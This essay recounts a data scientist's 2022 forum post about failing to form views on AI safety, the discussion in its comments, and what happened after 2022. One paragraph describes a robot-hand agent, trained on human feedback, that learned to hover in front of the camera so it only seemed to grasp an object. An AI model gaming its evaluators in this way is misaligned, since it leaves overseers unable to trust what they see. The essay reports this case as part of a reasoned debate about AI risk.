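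She liked this book far more. The technical parts seemed credible to her, and "the equations were actually math". Russell tied the risk to existing systems such as recommendation engines, and pointed out that people already spend so much time on computers that a strong AI on the internet could manipulate them fairly easily. His AGI could outdo people without being godlike, because many systems of human ability could pass information to each other much faster than humans can. He gave no enormous numbers and did not try to frighten anyone. He also explained what current AI lacked and why deep learning, the method behind most recent progress, would not automatically produce AGI.

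Russell convinced her that AI safety was "not some random nonsense" and that people could work on it in meaningful ways. But she still thought it was very far from being relevant to any method she knew, and that several leaps of progress would have to come first. Russell also thought deep learning alone would not lead to AGI, but she already believed this before reading him, which she puts down to gut feeling. The book made the danger more believable by tying it to present-day AI, but it did not challenge her sense that the danger was a long way off.

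### Asking the converted

Friends in the Finnish group also sent her articles and blog posts. These rarely settled a disagreement and sometimes left her less convinced, which puzzled her friends as much as her. It took her "way too long", she writes, to ask what they had read before they were convinced. They usually answered that they had always thought the subject was important and had started reading for that reason. She later explained that they had not invented the arguments themselves, but had already expected AI to change the world and were quickly supportive when they heard that people were working on its dangers.

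That made her wonder whether practical experience with AI made people harder to convince, although her friends stayed worried as they learned more about ML. She looked for more cases on AGI Safety Fundamentals, the online course she took in the winter of 2022. When she signed up, she asked for a group with at least one other person from industry, but did not get one. Judging by the introductions in the course's chat, few of the hundreds of participants came from industry.

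She privately messaged five people in the chat who seemed to have a background in data science or ML. One did not reply. Another had become interested in AI safety before data science, so she left that person out. The other three had worked in ML before they took an interest in AI safety. They had first heard of it from different sources, including 80,000 Hours and LessWrong, but all three said *Superintelligence* had deeply influenced them.

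The person she had left out later commented on her post. They had done a little academic AI work before discovering AI safety, and had a generally good opinion of *Superintelligence* but had not mentioned it in their original reply. Hyvärinen answered that, had she known, she could have counted four people, making the result four out of four, or three out of four if the book had not really influenced this person.

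The answers refute the idea that nobody with a background in ML finds the book persuasive, which Hyvärinen might have believed after reading it herself. But they are very weak evidence of how often it persuades such people. If the book had deeply influenced only 37% of them, three picked at random would all name it about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). And her sample was far from random, because she looked on a course for people interested in AI safety, which someone who had read *Superintelligence* and dismissed it was unlikely to take. The course's reading list also included a chapter of the book, which may have brought it to mind.

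Hyvärinen called the sample "very anecdotal". She concluded only tentatively that the book might be a good introduction after all, at least for people who end up in the field. Perhaps they liked the multiverse aliens, or could ignore them because the rest seemed credible enough. Among other things, she still wondered whether something was wrong with her for finding the aliens unconvincing.

### "AI safety compatible"

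She found the course a strain. Each week she met a small group for an hour and a half to discuss the readings, and she found herself sorting them into "trivially true" and "irrelevant, not how anything works". She knew this was not a useful way to think, and wished she could find the material as engaging as the others seemed to. Some participants in an earlier round had also found the readings abstract and wanted more about current ML. Courses of this kind have since moved in that direction. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), for example, covers capability trends and evidence for misalignment.

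She also disliked the vocabulary. The course notes described an experiment in which an agent learned to "deceive" the person evaluating it. People watched short clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the better clip, and the system learned from their choices. The hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hover between the object and the camera, where it only appeared to be grasping it. Hyvärinen described this as human evaluators being bad at labelling images. The distinction matters because AI safety researchers also worry about systems that would mislead people on purpose, and using "deceive" for both makes an accident look deliberate. The course's designer later reworded the passage.

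As the weeks went by she talked more, and her friends in Finland began asking her to write her thoughts down instead of telling her to read more. From outside, the course seemed to be working, but after each meeting she felt relieved ("phew, they didn't notice anything"), which made her realise that she had not been taking part as herself. She had been in a mode she calls "me but AI safety compatible", in which she was relaxed about what future systems might be able to do, moved easily between human, animal and machine learning, used the right slang, and spoke of AI safety as something that "we" should work on. She even liked *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's long fan fiction.

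She jokingly compared this to inner misalignment, in which a system behaves well in training but has learned a different goal from the one its designers intended. The mode helped her learn more from people, who she thought might not want to deal with her uncertainty all the time. But while she was in it she could hardly access her own intuitions, so a good argument changed only the views of the person she was pretending to be.

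A leader of another group on the course commented that they had deliberately encouraged scepticism. Hyvärinen replied that everyone she had ever discussed AI safety with was in favour of critical thinking, including her own group and its leader. Part of the difficulty was time, since five people discussing five texts in an hour and a half have about three minutes each per text. But she thought the bigger problem was that people can perform scepticism. Participants know that they are supposed to question everything and then, probably, reach much the same conclusions as the rest of the field. So they raise the expected kinds of objection, which a group leader who does not know them cannot tell from real doubt.

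Doubt is often too vague to make a good question. When Hyvärinen was a first-year maths student, a professor told her class that he used to ask students why they had kept quiet when they did not understand a concept. They said they had not understood enough to ask anything sensible, so he accepted "I did not understand anything" as a valid question in his lectures. Hyvärinen recalled that this helped somewhat, but she still often did not raise her hand.

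## The 2022 post, its readers and what followed

The post grew out of a career club meeting in 2022. Three people came: Hyvärinen, a software developer and someone about to start a research fellowship in AI governance, which deals with the rules and institutions around AI. They meant to talk about work but ended up debating mesa-optimisers. A mesa-optimiser is a trained program that itself looks for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the one its makers intended. The debate confused all three of them, and Hyvärinen asked why people believed it was possible to build safe AI at all. Her friend took this to mean that she expected AI to destroy humanity within a few decades and saw no way to prevent it. That was not her view, but she could not explain what she believed.

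The next day she texted her friend that she still felt weird, as she did almost every time she tried to understand AI safety. As best she could describe the feeling, she wanted her friend to know that she was trying, or perhaps that she was afraid. She could not tell what she was afraid of, so she began writing to find out.

Sharing the text with strangers scared her too. She worried that readers would get angry that she disliked *Superintelligence*, and that nobody would want to work with her if she later wanted to work on AI safety. She let the friends who appear in the post read it first, and published it on 17 April 2022. It was an entry in the EA Forum's *Community Builder Writing Contest*, which offered $20,000 in prizes. In November it won first place out of 53 entries. By then the contest organiser's priorities had shifted heavily towards AI safety, so the post is unlikely to have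 won for its scepticism.

### What stopped her from deciding

At the end of *How I failed to form views on AI safety*, Hyvärinen was neither convinced of AI risk nor ready to dismiss it. She now knew most of the arguments, at least on the surface, and suspected that facts were not the main obstacle. She blamed poor communication, some difference in thinking she could not identify, and motivated reasoning, which means reaching the conclusion one wants.

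In conversation, Hyvärinen could not tell what technical assumptions people were making. When somebody described a future system, she wanted to know how accurate it had to be and where its data came from. She could follow Bostrom's scenarios, in which nearly everything is technically possible, and she understood her daily work, but she had no idea how others knew which limits still applied to cases between the two. When she asked what a term meant, the people using it sometimes noticed that they were not sure either.

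People also answered her questions with links. If she had already read the text, they might give up and say it was fine to have different views, but she wanted to hear why it had convinced them. She guessed that some sent links because they feared saying something wrong and putting her off the subject even more. She held back too, because she did not want to insult anyone. One reader replied to the post with a link and apologised for being "another frustrating person" who sent them. Hyvärinen read the article, was mostly unmoved, and wrote that she did not know what she was supposed to do next.

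She had more trouble explaining the difference in thinking, and mostly listed explanations she thought were wrong. She was not indifferent to abstract causes. Saving the world sounded very motivating to her, whereas her donations to GiveWell made her think, at most, that the number had a nice colour. She did not lack empathy with machines either. She felt for her robot vacuum cleaner, apologised to her Python scripts, and had to remind herself that GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, could not lie to her on purpose because it did not know what was true. Mathematical talent did not seem to explain the difference either, as she could name 15 people who were better at maths than she was, and only one of them was interested in AI safety.

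Another possible explanation was that she was too attached to the limits of present-day ML. She answered that if ML is going to produce AGI, some of its basic limits must apply to AGI too. For example, a model cannot learn a pattern missing from its training data. Enthusiasts sometimes took this to mean that a model can do only things it has seen a direct example of, which is false. A program that sorts complaints can handle a complaint nobody has made before, but it cannot learn that complaints increase in December if nobody recorded the dates.

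### Afraid of both answers

Hyvärinen accepted that her wishes might be affecting her judgement, but thought they pulled her towards believing in AI risk. It would have been an "awfully convenient" cause for her. It was supposed to matter to everyone alive or yet to be born, few people outside EA took it seriously, and there was money for any reasonable project. People she admired worked on it, and it needed people with her training. She thought she would be happier if she could press a button that made her understand AI risk and believe in it.

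Believing in AI risk would have meant that almost everyone who had taught her about AI or worked with her was wrong, and most of her friends outside EA would probably not have taken her seriously. But the practical changes seemed manageable. She would try to change jobs, or else move her volunteering to AI safety.

The possibility that AI risk was not a priority frightened her more. It would mean that a movement that prided itself on evidence and reason had made a huge mistake and was getting more wrong every year, and she would have to wonder what else it had got wrong. Each time she met someone from EA, she would have to choose between hiding her opinion and risking the chance to work together. She might leave the movement, since she saw herself as "just a random person" who could not correct the mistake from inside.

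This is a good reply to anyone who thinks she doubted AI risk because doubt was comfortable, but it applies only to the later years. When she first heard the arguments, she had little invested in EA, and not believing them spared her a lot of reading. By 2022 she had reasons to want and to fear each answer, so staying undecided may have been easiest.

She tested one of the fears by asking her EA friends whether they would still be her friends if she stopped investigating AI risk and treated it as unimportant by default. They talked for a few hours, and her friends said they would, and that they would still want her in the group, at least unless she began actively working against AI safety. They would not be very surprised, since they thought many people had fuzzy opinions. She concluded that the pressure to have a coherent view came from herself.

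She did not want to stay undecided, because she thought people who do not know what they are doing can cause a lot of damage. Until she knew how important AI safety was, she would let herself care only about "estimating its importance". She wondered whether this was risk aversion, and whether her attitude to uncertainty was the real disagreement she had been looking for.

### The views she did state

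The reading had convinced Hyvärinen that AI safety would not be easy. In her experience, it was hard to get even a narrow model, one built for a single job, to do what people wanted. She would not board a spaceship steered by machine learning, because she did not know how anyone could prove that the model was doing what it should. Steering a spaceship seemed far easier to her than carrying out "what humans want", which people find hard to define. She also reasoned that a safe AGI, as a special case of an AGI, should be harder to build than just any AGI.

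She also rejected the idea that a system would pick up human values as a by-product of becoming intelligent. Her university's most popular open online course suggested that a superintelligence told to make paperclips would be clever enough to realise that nobody wanted the Earth turned into a paperclip factory. She would once have half accepted this, but now it annoyed her, and she planned to ask the professor responsible why the course included it. The orthogonality thesis counters the course's argument, since a system can understand what people meant without having the goal of doing it, just as a swindler can understand a victim's wishes.

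She did not understand why AI safety researchers thought a safe system was possible. She supposed that one could assume it was possible in theory as long as nobody had proved that the required properties contradicted each other, but the best results of machine learning in practice often fall short of the theoretical best. When a reader concluded that she must consider AI very dangerous, she replied that the reader had misunderstood her in the same way as her friend at the career club. She thought that safety was hard but not necessarily impossible, and that the danger depended on how much power people gave to such systems.

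She doubted that anyone would build AGI. Her gut feeling made her "fairly sure" that deep learning alone would not produce it. A commenter, Oliver Sourbut, asked how sure she was and listed techniques that developers might combine with deep learning, such as memory, automatically generated tasks and self-play, in which a program improves by competing against copies of itself. She doubted that combining more and more methods would make a system more general, especially in natural language processing. GPT-3 delighted her because it showed how much statistics could capture about language, but she did not see it as a direct step towards an AI that could do science. She suspected that the available data contained little of what it takes to do science well.

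She still thought that relying heavily on powerful but unsafe systems could be an existential risk, whether or not they used AI, and that such systems did not have to be general. She therefore found AI governance easier to understand than much of the technical work, because rules could stop people from depending on untrustworthy systems. In the post she wanted more attention to dangers other than superintelligence, and suggested that someone write down what less powerful systems could not do. But she did not see why AI should be much more likely than an engineered disease to cause extinction.

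### One per cent or fifty

In the comments under *How I failed to form views on AI safety*, Otto Barten, who had met Hyvärinen at an EA conference, asked her to estimate three probabilities: that humanity builds AGI within 100 years, that this AGI leads to superintelligence, and that the superintelligence destroys humanity. Multiplied together, they give the chance that all three happen. He gave his own figures, which he described as "not based on much". She did not enjoy putting numbers on such things, but agreed so that she could later check whether she had changed her mind.

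| Step | Hyvärinen | Barten |
|---|---|---|
| AGI within 100 years | 1% | 50% |
| Superintelligence, if there is AGI | 99% | 70% |
| Destruction of humanity, if there is superintelligence | 80% | 40% |
| All three | about 0.8% | 14% |

Barten's total is about 18 times hers because he thought AGI was much more likely. She was more pessimistic than he was about both of the later steps. With his 50% for AGI, her total would have been 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.8, or about 40%, nearly three times his.

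The two high figures are less solid than they look. She gave 99% because she was thinking of the modest kind she knew from Russell, a team of AGIs that communicate faster than people. She thought Bostrom's kind was much less likely. She would "spontaneously" say 80% for the other figure but gave no argument for it, though that is high for a system that might be only somewhat better than a team of people. The total also excludes dangers from systems that are not AGI, so it is not her estimate of overall AI risk.

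Even 0.8% is not obviously small enough to ignore. With about eight billion people alive, it means an expected loss of some 63 million lives, without counting future generations. Someone who multiplies probabilities by losses could accept her figure and still put AI risk near the top of the list, provided something useful could be done about it, but someone who wants to be fairly sure of a danger before working on it would not give it that priority. This fits her suspicion that attitudes to risk were part of the disagreement. Her figure also falls within the "0–10%" that had annoyed her so much when an astronomer gave it in the newspaper.

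### The doctor and the joint

Barten asked whether she thought AGI was impossible or just a long way off. She did not think it was certainly impossible, but was very pessimistic about anything like current ML leading to it. He agreed that nobody had the right algorithms yet. But nobody knew when someone would find them, so he thought it was overconfident to be 99% sure that thousands of researchers would fail for a hundred years.

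Hyvärinen replied that algorithms were not the only obstacle, because a system also needs data. She imagined an automatic doctor whose patients can photograph themselves and take their own temperature, but may not be able to tell whether a joint moves normally. Doctors judge this by touch, and nobody records what they feel. To collect such data, doctors would have to wear gloves that tracked their movements during examinations, and somebody would have to store the results with each doctor's interpretation. Online shops get data about purchases as a by-product of selling, but she did not expect joint examinations to produce data in the same way. Much of the existing data is disorganised and unlabelled.

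Barten answered that people do not learn medicine like this. They first acquire general intelligence and can then learn a new task from a few examples. He argued that an AGI could do the same, and could collect any information it lacked by filming joints or sending a robot to feel them. He suggested that he and Hyvärinen might differ in imagination. She thought they might differ instead in how likely they considered it that somebody would build what people can imagine.

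His answer deals with the doctor but takes for granted the general intelligence whose origin was in dispute. He wrote that humans acquire it "apparently, somewhere", and nobody had shown what data a machine would need to acquire it. Hyvärinen did not press this point. She conceded that her example was not that great and that a generally intelligent system could plan how to get missing data. She kept the narrower claim that nobody could develop such intelligence from a single source such as text, however much of it there was. Barten thought she might be right, but he pointed out that language models kept improving as they grew, with no apparent limit. It bothered him that nobody could rule out reaching AGI that way.

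When she came back to the discussion, she said her opinions kept changing. She still thought a fixed collection of text was not enough, but suggested that a model trained on text could perhaps talk to people and learn which things in the world its words referred to. If its knowledge of language was rich enough, it might not need many such connections. She worried that she was treating the model too much like a person.

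She also still thought that generality might not matter most. She saw that this was a reason to take AI risk more seriously, since somebody is more likely to build either an advanced narrow system or an AGI than to build an AGI specifically.

### What other readers made of it

Richard Ngo, who had designed AGI Safety Fundamentals, liked the post and suspected that Hyvärinen remained unconvinced largely because her standards of evidence were unusually high. He did not find *Superintelligence* or *Human Compatible* very persuasive himself. After reading her complaint about the word "deceive", he changed the course notes. He replaced a description of an agent "learning to deceive the human evaluator" with one of behaviour that "misled" the evaluator, and added that deliberate deception was probably beyond current agents. He was also writing new material that would drop the concept of mesa-optimisers,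 which had started the argument at the career club.

Ngo then argued at length with Rohin Shah and another commenter, Habryka, about Russell's proposal for machines that learn what people want. Ngo thought it accounted for less than 5% of the conceptual work needed to make AI safe, and probably less than 1%. Shah considered it much more promising, although he gave even odds that one well-known objection would ultimately defeat it. It was the main proposal in the book that had seemed credible to Hyvärinen. People who knew the field far better than she did disagreed about it, so she could not have settled the matter by finding out what the experts thought.

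Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, advised her to work on something else. He wrote that she could be a good organiser without a view on AI risk, and could say that "a senior AGI safety person" had given her permission not to have one. One reader found this cultish, until Irving explained that the permission was a joke. Another reader, colin, disagreed with the advice, thinking that Hyvärinen had examined the arguments more rigorously than anyone else they had read. If she continued, colin thought, she would find either assumptions that the field had failed to explain or real flaws in its case. Hyvärinen thanked Irving for the permission but was not ready to give up. She still thought AI risk was her best chance of understanding any existential risk in detail, which would help her compare it with other causes.

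A commenter called rachelAF, who had an academic background in ML, offered a simpler explanation for Hyvärinen's difficulty. She wrote that there was no definitive argument for AI risk, "just a collection of fuzzy arguments and intuitions", and that hearing about an intuition does not help someone who does not share it. Another reader's experience supports this. Caleb had accepted *Superintelligence* right away, but felt less able to give principled reasons the more he learned, and mostly relied on the average opinion of people he respected in EA. If this is common, some people may have had no decisive argument to give when Hyvärinen asked what had convinced them. Their intuitions could still be right, and her own doubts about deep learning also rested on an intuition.

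### After 2022

Her expectations about the technology have held up less well than her complaints about the debate. By late 2026, language models, which are built with deep learning, could write complex software and prove new mathematical theorems, so GPT-3 now looks much more like a step towards automated science than she thought. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, published in early 2026, describes AI that can match or outdo humans as an imminent breakthrough. The organisation already took AI risk very seriously in 2022, so its view alone is weak evidence that expert opinion has moved. But after this much progress in four years, a 1% chance of AGI within a hundred years is very hard to defend.

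Her narrower claims have held up better. Developers now train their best models on people's ratings of the models' answers and on tasks where a program can check the result, as well as on a fixed collection of text. This is close to the possibility she raised at the end of her discussion with Barten, although the models need far more practice than she seems to have had in mind. Whether such a system still counts as "deep learning alone" depends on how one defines the term.

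Hyvärinen had planned to find someone who would explain their own thinking and put up with her "messy views", to look into how people calculate the probability of existential risks, and to read *The Alignment Problem*, a third popular book on the subject. She also considered writing a short introduction to AI safety in Finnish, which she meant to publish only if she liked the result. She told a reader it would be nice to have one by a technical person rather than "an astronomer or a paleontologist". Judging by their titles, none of the other posts on her profile in May 2024 is about AI safety.

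Hyvärinen's February 2024 guide to career advising shows that she still had serious doubts when she talked to people who wanted to enter the field. Her profile included the words "confused about AI safety" in May 2024 and still did in March 2026. But people seldom update such lines, and she may have written this one years earlier, so it does not establish what she thinks now or whether the progress since 2022 has changed her 1% figure.
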